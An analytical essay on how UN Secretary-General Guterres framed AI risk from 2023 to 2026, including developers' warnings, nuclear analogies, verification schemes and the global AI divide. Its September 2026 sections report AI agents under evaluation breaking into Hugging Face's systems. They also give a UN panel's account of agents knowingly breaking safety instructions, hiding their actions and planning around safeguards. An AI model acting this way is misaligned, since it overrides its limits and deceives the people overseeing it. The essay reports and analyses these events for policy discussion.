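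Guterres returned to stronger language at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In *Secretary-General: Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, Guterres (2026) said that AI could be humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and "could also become one of its greatest risks".

### September 2026: the developers return

In the summer of 2026, before Guterres met the press on 16 September, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that leading companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk were among those who agreed that development needed to slow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them, saying that each company had to make sure its own technology was safe. President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy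 humanity "a HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

According to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), Guterres gave nearly half of his opening remarks to AI. He said a growing number of the people building AI were warning that development was racing ahead of our understanding of its dangers. "Some call for a pause. Many call for guardrails," he said, as quoted by the Indian news site Asianet Newsable. He added that the world could not ignore these concerns, especially when they came from people on the front lines of development.

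In these two sentences, Guterres acknowledged the call for a pause without endorsing it, and his use of "many" made guardrails, which he had long wanted, sound like the majority view. He did not say who the "some" and the "many" were, or that at least one major company disagreed with both. The contrast is also misleading for Amodei, who wanted both a slower pace and stronger oversight.

Guterres then explained why he was not backing voluntary pauses by companies. Pauses that were "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" would not solve the problem, he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He added that "if we believe" development should slow when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions", but did not say whether he believed this himself. Asked about a summit, he said there was no time to prepare one for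 the following week, though it would make "full sense at the right moment". His strongest language also came during questions, when he said, without attributing the warning to developers, that a race to the bottom on safety could lead one day to "a gigantic disaster at global level".

Six days later, in his farewell address to the General Assembly, he repeated the two sentences almost word for word, as the Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported. By then he was also making the developers' main point himself. *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) quotes him as saying that the power of AI was "racing ahead of our ability to understand its full consequences". In the same speech he attributed nearly the same words to AI's developers.

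### Responsible pacing

In his farewell address, Guterres also made a new request, calling on leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", along with additional safeguards, and to work towards an international framework for managing AI risk under "credible and independent oversight" (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). Responsible pacing means matching the speed of AI development to the safeguards available. He asked the countries leading the technology to share information about emerging risks, cooperate on testing and agree on common safeguards.

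The phrase resembles the title of Amodei's essay, published ten days earlier. It is a useful compromise because a government that rejects a pause can accept pacing, which could in principle mean going faster once the safeguards are ready. It is also vague, because Guterres did not say who would set the pace, which test results should slow a developer down, or what would happen to a developer that refused. He asked leaders only to advance the conditions for pacing AI.

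His own standard of 16 September requires a slowdown to be coordinated, verifiable and evenly applied. Shared testing would help with verification, but only if outsiders can see which systems a company is training as well as those it chooses to submit. The hardest part is getting rivals to agree. Trump told the same Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a government that believes this will see any slowdown as a step towards losing unless it can be sure its competitors are slowing too.

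On 21 September, the Scientific Panel released its first thematic brief, an assessment of the Hugging Face breach. In the accompanying press release, United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel uses "loss of control" for cases where people cannot count on being able to direct, constrain or stop an AI system that acts on its own. Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for it: a goal at odds with what people want, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

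The Panel offered two readings of the incident. The first was that the people responsible had neglected basic cybersecurity and safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. Responsible pacing is a good answer to that, because slower development would give safeguards time to catch up. The second, which the Panel considered graver, was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. "This is not only a question of speed," the Panel said, because safeguards designed today might fail once agents understood and could plan around them. If that is right, extra time helps only if researchers use it to find a better method of training or control, and nobody can say how long that would take.

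The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems would stay controllable. The brief describes one incident, though Bengio said that AI systems with misaligned goals had been observed in other cases too. The brief still gave Guterres something he had lacked in 2023, an assessment of a real event by people who did not speak for the companies involved.

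### What the borrowed alarm gains and what it risks

Guterres could cite the developers' warnings as statements against their own interest, a kind of testimony that courts have long found persuasive. A company head who says that the company's product could end in disaster invites regulation and may frighten customers. Critics can attribute the same warning from a UN official to ignorance or a wish for more power. They find it harder to dismiss engineers this way, although Trump's remark shows that some still try.

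Guterres also drew on the developers' warnings for their expertise. In June 2023 he admitted that states and international organisations found it hard to "compete from the scientific and technical point of view" with the companies. He could not have assessed a frontier model himself, and the UN then had no scientific body to do it for him.

But these warnings can also serve the companies' interests. Saying that a product might threaten humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. Large companies can benefit from strict rules if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply, and a coordinated slowdown might protect those already in the lead. The warnings may still be sincere, but listeners cannot treat them purely as confessions. On this point, it is easier to trust someone like Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was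 leaving the industry over these fears, than an executive who issues a warning and keeps building.

Guterres told reporters in June 2023 that OpenAI's chief executive had met the UN's senior managers, and that the people at the front line of AI were now "the first to say that regulation is needed". He added that it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean". His doubt was reasonable, because a company that asks for regulation may mean a licence for future models, a voluntary code or a law that applies mainly to its competitors.

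Guterres responded by calling for governments, AI companies, scientists and civil society to work out the rules together. He said it would be a disaster if the companies refused regulation, or if they left the matter to governments and carried on as before. He had little choice but to involve them, since they held the information that any regulator would need. The drawback is that the firms being regulated help decide what counts as a risk, and they are more likely to dwell on dangers from future systems than on complaints about the ones they already sell. Three years later, the day after his farewell address, company chiefs briefed the Security Council.

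Developers' expertise is also narrower than the claims Guterres used it to support. They know how their systems perform in tests, but whether a failure would grow into a global catastrophe depends partly on how governments, armies and markets respond, and AI engineers have no special authority on that. The Panel is better placed to judge this because its members' fields include public health, human rights and childhood development as well as machine learning.

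### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some researchers think the alarm does damage even when it is sincere. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, made this case in March 2023 in reply to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. They argued that talk of imagined future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without consent and concentrating power. They said it also shifted blame from the people who build and sell AI to the machine itself. Their criticism applies even more to the May statement, which mentioned no harm from AI other than extinction.

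Guterres made a version of this objection in his June 2023 remarks, when he said that generative AI "must not distract us from the damage digital technology is already doing to ...". He then listed the effects of online hate and lies on conflict, democracy, human rights and public health, ending each sentence with "now".

The coverage suggests that the Secretary-General was right to worry. He had called the briefing to discuss a code of conduct for digital platforms, but Massoud's report led with nuclear war. It also presented his complaint that people were misusing social media to target UN peacekeepers as a complaint about AI. This is only one article, but it shows how coverage of a speech can focus on a quoted warning about extinction instead of the speech's main subject.

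Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found some evidence against the distraction argument in survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. The finding counts against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of concern. It is weaker evidence about diplomats, whose time is limited and who can negotiate only a few texts at once.

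Another reply is that the two kinds of harm often need the same remedies. Independent testing, incident reporting and access for outside researchers would help expose both a chatbot that encourages self-harm and an agent that evades its instructions. By 2026 it had also become harder to separate present harms from future ones. In its July report, the Panel linked deaths to chatbots that reinforce whatever their users already believe, and warned that nobody had a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

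The overlap is only partial, because a slower pace at the frontier would not help a child whom an existing chatbot is already misleading, and a safety test designed for children would not stop an agent from breaking into another company's systems. In his farewell address, Guterres asked for both responsible pacing for the most powerful systems and a firm rule that children "must never become the test subjects for unregulated systems".

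## Comparisons with nuclear weapons

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on the problems of atomic energy. Guterres has drawn on nuclear history for five purposes: to convey how dangerous AI could be, to suggest an international agency, to urge rival powers to cooperate, to argue that accountability earns trust, and to warn against connecting AI to nuclear weapons. The last concerns actual nuclear weapons, so it is not a comparison. A government can accept any one of the other four arguments and reject the rest. For example, AI could be much less dangerous than nuclear war and still need inspectors.

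### The size of the danger

In June 2023, Guterres relayed the experts' view that AI was a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war", but he did not say in what respect. The phrase could mean that an AI catastrophe is as likely as nuclear war, would kill as many people, or deserves as much attention from governments.

Nobody has evidence about an AI catastrophe comparable to the evidence about nuclear weapons. Scientists know what a nuclear warhead does to a city because the United States destroyed two, and governments have since carried out about two thousand tests. They also know which countries have the weapons and roughly how many. Estimates of AI risk depend on reasoning about systems that do not exist yet, and on tests and incidents involving weaker ones. A nuclear war would normally start with somebody's order, whereas the loss of control that some developers fear would not require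 one.

The comparison is a reason to take AI seriously, but it is a poor guide to policy. Guterres wants states to eliminate nuclear weapons, and until they do, the treaty system tries to limit how many states have them. He wants AI, however, to be widely available. In Geneva in July 2026, he promised proposals for a fund to build skills, data and affordable computing power "everywhere". The two positions are compatible because AI has uses that nuclear weapons lack, such as reading medical scans and forecasting the weather, but this large difference weakens the comparison.

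### An atomic agency for AI

Guterres also told reporters in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though only member states could create it. Three weeks earlier, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had made a similar proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), writing that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the IAEA, with the authority to inspect systems and require audits.

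Guterres was less specific in the Security Council on 18 July, when he welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. These organisations do very different work. The IAEA's inspectors check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The aviation body's members agree on safety standards for national authorities to apply. The climate panel assesses research and makes no rules. Guterres described the new body's tasks, including "monitoring and governance" through mechanisms that states would agree on, broadly enough to fit any of the three.

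Of the three, the atomic agency is the most useful to a speaker. Mentioning it brings nuclear weapons to mind without any claim about how dangerous AI is, and reminds governments that they have opened a feared technology to inspection before. Few people find the aviation organisation stirring, but it may be the closer model, since its members want the industry to grow as well as to be safe.

An exact copy of the IAEA would probably disappoint Guterres. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which sites to open to inspectors. Those five include the United States and China, so an AI agency with the same rules would have the least access in the two countries where companies build most frontier AI. The IAEA also cannot force a country to comply. Its board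 can report a violation to the Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto action there.

### What would the inspectors count?

Guterres himself provided the best objections to the nuclear model, shortly before he welcomed it. Speaking in French at that point, he gave three reasons why governing AI would be complex:

- Powerful models are already widely available to the public.
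- AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace", unlike nuclear material and chemical and biological agents.
- The private sector leads AI development to a degree that has few parallels in other strategic technologies.

He then turned to existing guidelines that could serve as starting points, and did not explain how an agency would get round these difficulties.

The most serious problem with the comparison is AI's lack of physical traces. Nuclear inspectors can do their work because they have physical material to check. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb, so its inspectors measure, seal and film stocks. An AI model consists of weights, the numbers that result from training, and even a very large model's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, then at the think tank Chatham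 House, rejected the IAEA as a template in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), partly because AI is so unlike a technology built on physical materials.

Supporters of the analogy reply that inspectors should count chips instead. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. Yonadav Shavit outlined a possible verification system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was processing. The developer would keep records detailed enough to prove which training run had produced those weights, and inspectors could check the snapshots against these records. Governments would also track chips from the factory, much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, so that nobody could secretly assemble enough for a large run.

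Mauricio Baker compared such schemes with the record of nuclear treaties in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation would be substantial, because engineers would have to develop ways of checking hardware without exposing company or state secrets, and governments would need at least a partial inspection system in place before a crisis made them want a complete one.

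Counting chips would address only some of the points Guterres raised. It could help inspectors detect a large new training run, but they could not recall a model that millions of people had already downloaded. Better methods may also let developers get the same results with fewer chips, in which case inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe give a more general reason for pessimism in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), a study of arms control across many technologies. They argue that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors then need very wide access to detect cheating, which exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. AI fits that description much better than enriched uranium does. An inspector in a data centre might have to examine chips that also serve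 hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency.

The history of nuclear weapons gives optimists some support, because it shows that states can slow the spread of a technology even when they cannot stop it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have the bomb within about a decade, and today nine do. But those states had a scarce material to control, and Guterres said AI requires no such material.

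### The example of Cold War rivals

In his farewell address on 22 September 2026, Guterres compared AI with nuclear weapons in a new way. The fullest account is *Генсек ООН сравнил эпоху ИИ с периодом ядерного противостояния*, from the Belarusian state news agency BelTA. According to this Russian version, he asked governments to build channels for dialogue, openness and trust because of their geopolitical rivalry, not in spite of it. He said that at a turning point in the Cold War, strategic rivals realised they needed to manage the existential risks they shared, and developed ways to limit misunderstandings, keep crises from growing and avert disaster. Moyo reported that he wanted governments to approach AI with "the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency".

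Guterres was comparing how governments behave, which is easier to defend than comparing the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. He did not name the turning point, but his description fits the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct hotline the following June. This required them only to be willing to talk to avoid an accidental war, without having to trust each other or admit inspectors.

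The analogy was also timely. Two days before the address, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a mechanism for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents with national security implications. Trump and Xi Jinping were to consider it at their summit, Slodkowski reported. Guterres said that governments with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibilities to humanity, according to Excélsior's *Guterres alerta sobre riesgo de fractura global y pide cooperación*. He was encouraging talks that the two powers had begun without him. Xi had not come to New York for the address.

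By 1962 American and Soviet leaders both knew that a nuclear war would destroy their own countries. The United States and China, by contrast, have described the danger of AI differently since the Security Council first discussed it in 2023, when China said that AI must not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. By September 2026 Trump was calling the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax, and it is hard for two governments to manage a shared existential risk if one of them denies that it exists. More than twenty countries signed a call for AI safety measures before the Assembly met, Excélsior reported, but the United States and China did not.

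Guterres also describes the Cold War more favorably than the record supports. The superpowers built the hotline only after they had come close to war, whereas he was asking for cooperation on AI before any such shock. Their restraint was also partial, since the world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in 1986. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer a reason for this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A state must let its rival see enough to be sure that it is complying, but not so much that the rival learns how to attack it, and they argue that this trade-off often prevented agreement during the Cold War.

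The precedent is therefore a good argument for Guterres's proposal to notify a rival about AI incidents but a weak one for his proposal of responsible pacing, which would require both sides to limit what they build. A hotline makes it less likely that one side will misread the other, but the nuclear hotline did nothing to slow the arms race. Governments controlled the warheads, while private companies control most frontier models, so a message between presidents about an AI incident would depend on what the companies had told them.

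In a 2024 message on nuclear disarmament, Guterres said that the regime against the use, testing and spread of nuclear weapons was weakening, and that the risk of their use was higher than at any time since the Cold War. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. That September, he still recommended the Cold War rivals' habits to AI developers. He could fairly argue that neglecting those habits has made the world more dangerous.

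### Nuclear energy as a trusted technology

Guterres has also used nuclear technology as a reassuring example. In Geneva in July 2026, he pointed to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy in response to people who see governance as the enemy of innovation. He said these are among "the technologies we trust most" and "earned that trust because we acted to hold their makers to account". He repeated the argument almost word for word in the Security Council on 24 November, where, according to Xinhua, he said the same standard must apply to AI.

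This appeals to companies' self-interest, because people will use a product more if they trust it. In aviation and medicine, for example, authorities certify an aircraft design before it carries passengers and approve a drug before doctors prescribe it, and both industries have prospered. These precedents support approval in advance, which is stricter than the common baselines and risk assessments that Guterres requested for frontier systems.

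Nuclear energy is a strange addition to the list. Many people do not trust it at all after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. The law also does not hold reactor makers to account in the way Guterres implied. Under the main international conventions on nuclear accidents, the plant's operator pays for the damage, and victims generally cannot sue the company that supplied the reactor. Governments agreed to this partly because suppliers would not otherwise have entered the business. The closest parallel in AI would be a rule making a hospital liable for a faulty model and protecting the developer, which is the reverse of what Guterres wants.

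The Secretary-General's argument did not need the example of nuclear energy. Nuclear operators do work under licences, inspections and strict duties to report incidents, but his claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that these requirements made nuclear energy safer, rather than trusted.

### Machines in the nuclear chain of command

Guterres also refers to nuclear weapons literally, when he warns about combining them with AI. In July 2023 he called the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons "deeply alarming" and urged states to agree that human control over the weapons "should never be withdrawn". He has repeated this demand more consistently than any of the comparisons. According to UN Geneva (2024), he told the Council in December 2024 that the potential integration of AI with nuclear weapons was particularly alarming. In September 2025 he said that any decision on using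 them "must rest with humans — not machines", according to the United Nations. By November 2026 he was calling the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems a recipe for catastrophe, in Xinhua's paraphrase. He said that humans alone must decide on the use of nuclear weapons for as long as the weapons existed.

The argument for human control over the use of nuclear weapons requires only that AI systems sometimes make mistakes and that a mistaken launch would be irreversible, so it holds whether or not AI resembles a bomb. Nuclear powers also lose little by accepting human control, since no leader wants to give away the decision. The United States, Britain and France committed themselves to it in 2022. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a month before Guterres raised the matter again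 in the Security Council.

The Secretary-General has warned about AI in nuclear command and control, but his remedy, that a human make the final decision, addresses only part of the risk. Command and control includes the satellites, radars and analysts that tell a leader whether an attack is under way. If software wrongly reports incoming missiles, a president who relies on it and has only minutes to respond still makes the decision personally. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. He had reasons to doubt the system. An officer whose system had been right every time for years might not doubt it, and a rule about who makes the final decision would not help.

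Banning AI from the whole chain would solve that problem but might create another. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn held expert workshops for the research organisation RAND and reported in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI could make nuclear war more likely, for instance by persuading a country that its rival could find and destroy its hidden missiles. But they also reported that better intelligence and monitoring could make both sides calmer, a possibility that the phrase "a recipe for catastrophe" ignores. Verification is a further weakness. Outsiders cannot easily tell what software a nuclear command centre is running, so for now they have to rely on each government's promise of human control, though each government has its own reasons to keep that promise.

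### From comparing dangers to comparing conduct

It would be easy to conclude that Guterres began with an alarming comparison in 2023 and replaced it with a more careful one in 2026. His speeches in between show a less orderly development:

| Date | Nuclear reference | What he used it for |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Experts rank AI with nuclear war; an agency like the IAEA | Severity, a new institution |
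| July 2023 | The IAEA as one of three models; human control of nuclear weapons | A new institution, nuclear command |
| 2024 | AI is "multiplying the danger" of nuclear weapons | Nuclear risk |
| December 2024 | AI's integration with nuclear weapons | Nuclear command |
| September 2025 | "From nuclear arms control to aviation safety"; nuclear decisions for humans | Proof that states can cooperate, nuclear command |
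| July 2026 | Nuclear energy earned trust | Accountability of companies |
| September 2026 | Cold War rivals managed "shared existential risks" | Cooperation between rivals |
| November 2026 | Nuclear energy earned trust; AI in command systems | Accountability of companies, nuclear command |

In 2024 Guterres reversed the comparison, treating nuclear weapons as the main danger and AI as one of the things making it worse. In September 2025, a year before the farewell address, he turned to arms control as an example of good conduct. He told the Council that the international community "has risen to the challenge" of destabilising technologies by agreeing rules and building institutions, UN News reported. He did not say which nuclear agreements he meant or which of their methods would suit AI. Klare, writing in an arms control journal about that month's meetings, described calls for more "international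 scrutiny of AI", which falls far short of limits that rivals can verify.

The 2026 passage improves on both earlier versions. It calls on the governments of rival powers to set up ways of talking before a misunderstanding turns into a crisis. It also avoids the objection about traces, since a government can report an incident without anyone counting models. But Guterres still used severe language. Six days before the address, he had listed "runaway" AI among three existential threats, according to Global Issues. In the Cold War passage itself, he spoke of managing "shared existential risks", in the English wording quoted by The Korea Times. That phrase links the sensible proposal to the claim that the American president rejects.

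In November, Guterres proposed direct communication channels, roughly on the grounds that one side might mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack. Rival governments that see this risk have reason to set up such a channel, even if they think the idea of AI causing human extinction is absurd.

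## The AI divide and the concentration of power

Guterres expressed worry about AI and great-power rivalry seven years before he asked governments to open direct channels about it. In his *Address to the 74th Session of the UN General Assembly* on 24 September 2019, Guterres (2019) said he feared a "Great Fracture" in which the two largest economies would create "two separate and competing worlds". Each would have its own currency, trade and financial rules, military strategy, and "internet and artificial intelligence capacities". He said the risk "may not yet be large, but it is real".

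Guterres did not name the two economies. Dawn's *UN chief warns of a world divided between US and China* (2019) did, but its summary of the passage mentioned rival internets, currencies and financial rules and left out AI. The reference to AI was easy to miss because it was one item in a list and the address did not mention AI anywhere else. He called for keeping "a universal system" in a multipolar world (one with several centres of power) with strong international institutions.

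Guterres revived the phrase in his farewell address of September 2026, which Xinhua's *UN General Assembly begins general debate* (2026) quotes at length. He now described the Fracture as "two rival blocs with separate economic, technological and security systems". He had also become more cautious about multipolarity. He called it irreversible but said it could take two forms. One was fragmentation, with zero-sum calculations and weakened institutions. He said the world was in many respects heading that way. He preferred "networked multipolarity", in which economic and technological ties connect many centres of influence under shared rules.

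The Fracture has partly happened. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have been developing their own. But the two economies still trade on a large scale and are far from being two sealed systems.

### From the digital divide to the AI divide

Besides the Great Fracture, which would force countries caught in it to choose between two suppliers of AI, Guterres worried that most countries would have little AI of their own and no say over anyone else's. He developed this concern from the older idea of a digital divide, which usually refers to unequal access to the internet. In November 2019 he said this divide could "aggravate" social divisions, according to UN News, which also reported that men had founded 90 per cent of the start-ups seeking venture capital. Such divisions also exist within rich countries,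 but by 2026 he was speaking mostly about a gap between countries.

In July 2023, Guterres asked the Security Council to work for AI that "bridges social, digital, and economic divides". He cited a finance-industry estimate that AI could contribute $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030, but didn't say which countries would receive it. He also warned that the technical and financial barriers to using AI were low, "including for criminals and terrorists". His concern there was that too many people could get AI, whereas three years later he complained that too few countries could. These complaints can both be fair, because using a model is cheap and building one is extremely expensive. Criminals only need to use a model, but a government that wants influence over the technology needs people who can build or at least adapt one.

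Guterres used sharper wording in New Delhi in February 2026, saying in *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* that without investment "many countries will be logged out of the AI age". In Geneva that July, he warned that the digital divide could "harden into an AI divide", which could in turn become "a development gap, a security gap and a sovereignty gap".

He did not explain the links, but they can be inferred. A country without AI skills and computing power may grow more slowly than its competitors, which is the development gap. It may also be unable to defend its networks against AI-enabled attacks. And if its schools, courts and hospitals come to depend on a foreign company's systems, decisions about how those institutions work will move abroad. The last link is the least certain, because most countries import aircraft and medicines without losing their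 sovereignty. Much depends on whether countries can switch suppliers and whether their own regulators can inspect what they buy.

In describing an AI divide, Guterres treated missing out on AI as a danger in itself. A country could suffer because it had no AI, and the remedy was to provide it. His warnings about autonomous weapons and runaway systems instead concerned harm from AI that somebody had built and released.

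The Secretary-General also used this frame to express hope. He said in Geneva that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most and electricity took a century, but AI "does not have to wait". If used well and shared widely, he said, it could compress decades of development into years and become "the great equalizer of the twenty-first century". One of his examples was a smallholder who plants with the same forecasts as the biggest agribusiness.

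Electricity is an awkward precedent, since AI cannot run without it and he acknowledged that it "is still arriving". The ITU estimated in 2025 that about 2.2 billion people were still offline. Economists at the International Monetary Fund were also less hopeful. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, and that better preparation and access would narrow the difference but probably not close it. This projection could be wrong, but it suggests that AI will widen the gap between countries unless something counteracts it, even if AI helps the smallholder.

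### A fund, a network and three billion dollars

The larger of the two remedies Guterres proposed is a Global Fund for AI. The Advisory Body had recommended one, but member states did not create it when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Instead, they asked him to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks such commitments. His report followed in July 2025. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes its options for helping every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". The tracking page marks this milestone as completed, but the milestone was only to submit the report. A year later, in Geneva, he was still promising to send the Assembly his recommendations for the Fund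 "shortly".

In New Delhi he had set a target of $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. He called this "less than one per cent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". New India Abroad's *AI must not replace human potential, but augment it* (2026) puts Microsoft's annual revenue at $305 billion and ranks it fourth among technology companies. One per cent of that is $3.05 billion, so the comparison is narrowly true of Microsoft and also true of the three companies ranked above it.

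The comparison makes the sum look affordable and implies that companies should pay, but in Geneva he asked member states to "back the Fund". Under the Compact, financing is voluntary, and he did not name a contributor in either speech. Countries that owed the UN $1.57 billion in regular dues at the end of 2025 may be reluctant to give twice that amount to an optional fund.

Guterres also said in Geneva that private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "by comparison, a rounding error". The Fund would do little to narrow that gap, since its full target is about 0.6 per cent of that year's private investment. Shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, the full target would come to roughly $22 million each.

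That could still pay for useful things such as training officials, collecting data in languages that commercial developers neglect, and renting computing time for universities. But a "minimum" capacity does not require anyone to catch up with the leaders, and it does nothing about the concentration of power. Much of the money for computing power would probably go to the companies that already dominate the market. In New Delhi, Guterres presented this as an advantage, saying the spread of AI would benefit everyone, "including the businesses building AI".

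The other remedy is a Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which links national centres to share knowledge and training. By July 2026, more than 20 member states, a little over a tenth of the UN's membership, had nominated centres. The Network can build on existing programmes, which makes it cheaper and easier to start than the Fund but also makes the number of nominations a poor measure of how much new capacity it will create.

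### Power as the common thread

In January 2026, when he presented his last annual priorities to the General Assembly, Guterres made his complaint about concentration part of a broader argument about wealth. He said that the richest one per cent held 43 per cent of global financial assets, a figure that covers wealth in general and not AI specifically, and that the very wealthy and their companies were "calling the shots like never before" (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General's General Assembly Remarks on Priorities for 2026*, 2026). "Look no further than artificial intelligence," he added, saying that AI and the algorithms that shape people's lives were too consequential for only a few companies to control. He called the concentration of power and wealth "morally indefensible", a judgement as blunt as the one he had passed on autonomous weapons.

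Power was the theme of his farewell address. Último Segundo's *Secretário-geral da ONU alerta para avanço de guerras e IA* (2026) reports, in Portuguese, that he told leaders the crises they faced were chapters of a single story, "the story of power", about how people use it and how it is changing. According to Moyo, he said that the balance of power had once depended on territory, industry and finance, but that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determined it. He described three movements of power: towards a multipolar world, from governments to "a handful of private corporations and individuals", and from humans to machines. The Associated Press quotes him as calling the second an "extraordinary transfer of power".

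This was a concise way to connect AI to war, climate change and inequality, and to the UN reforms he wanted. allAfrica's *« L'IA change effectivement la donne », affirme António Guterres* (2026) points to the mismatch behind the speech between shifting power and oversight institutions that remain largely those of 1945.

But the three movements are hard to reconcile. In a multipolar world, power spreads out among states, and in January Guterres had noted that developed economies' share of world output was shrinking every day. Yet he called the power of AI "highly-concentrated". If AI matters as much as he said, the world may be less multipolar than it appears from economic statistics. As for the transfer to machines, handing a decision to software normally gives power to whoever controls the software. A machine gains power at everyone's expense only if people lose control of it, and distributing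 AI more fairly would not prevent that.

In the Security Council debate of 24 November, he described the cause as an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry. In 2023 he had told the Council that the world needed a race "to develop AI for good". According to Yeni Şafak, he said in November that AI's demand for energy, water, critical minerals and industrial capacity was creating tensions within communities and between countries. He said that developing countries had had little influence over technologies that would increasingly shape their economies, and that "we cannot allow an AI divide to instigate other types of divides".

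The race gave the Council a reason to discuss a subject that development officials would otherwise handle. It also complicated the claim that some countries are excluded from AI, since those that supply the minerals or host the data centres are part of the industry even if they have no control over it. Guterres said the question was who controls AI, who benefits and who bears the consequences. Some developers had long acknowledged the concern about control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023 that its development could not be left solely to the private sector, according to the United Nations record.

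### Who has the computing power

Independent research supports the claim about concentration. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, covers 500 AI supercomputers. The United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in the dataset and China about 15 per cent. Companies' share rose from around 40 per cent in 2019 to around 80 per cent in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. The hardware for the largest system, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost an estimated $7 billion, more than twice the target for the Global Fund. The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese systems may be harder to find, so the national shares are approximate, but the US lead over every other country is too large for that to matter much.

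Researchers at Oxford University found data centres where companies and institutions can rent computing power for AI in only 32 countries, The New York Times reported in *The Global A.I. Divide* (2025). They also found that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the data centres that others use for AI work. This is good evidence for the sovereignty gap, because even a country with a large data centre on its soil may not control it.

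A country's lack of AI data centres is weaker evidence that it is "logged out" than that it has little part in building or controlling AI. A hospital there can use a data centre abroad over the internet, or run a small, freely available model on its own machines. The divide in building and controlling AI is therefore much wider than the divide in using it, and Guterres's phrase does not distinguish between them.

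Governments at the Geneva Dialogue seem to have recognised this difference. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that AI divides were a recurring theme, and that the summary stressed moving beyond access towards the capacity to "develop, shape and govern AI". Delegations from 163 countries attended, fewer than the "193 nations" Guterres had pictured taking part together.

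### Who welcomed the language

Governments readily agreed on the divide itself. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a US-drafted resolution on AI that called for closing digital divides between and within countries. That July it adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, also by consensus and with more than 140 sponsors, many of them developing countries.

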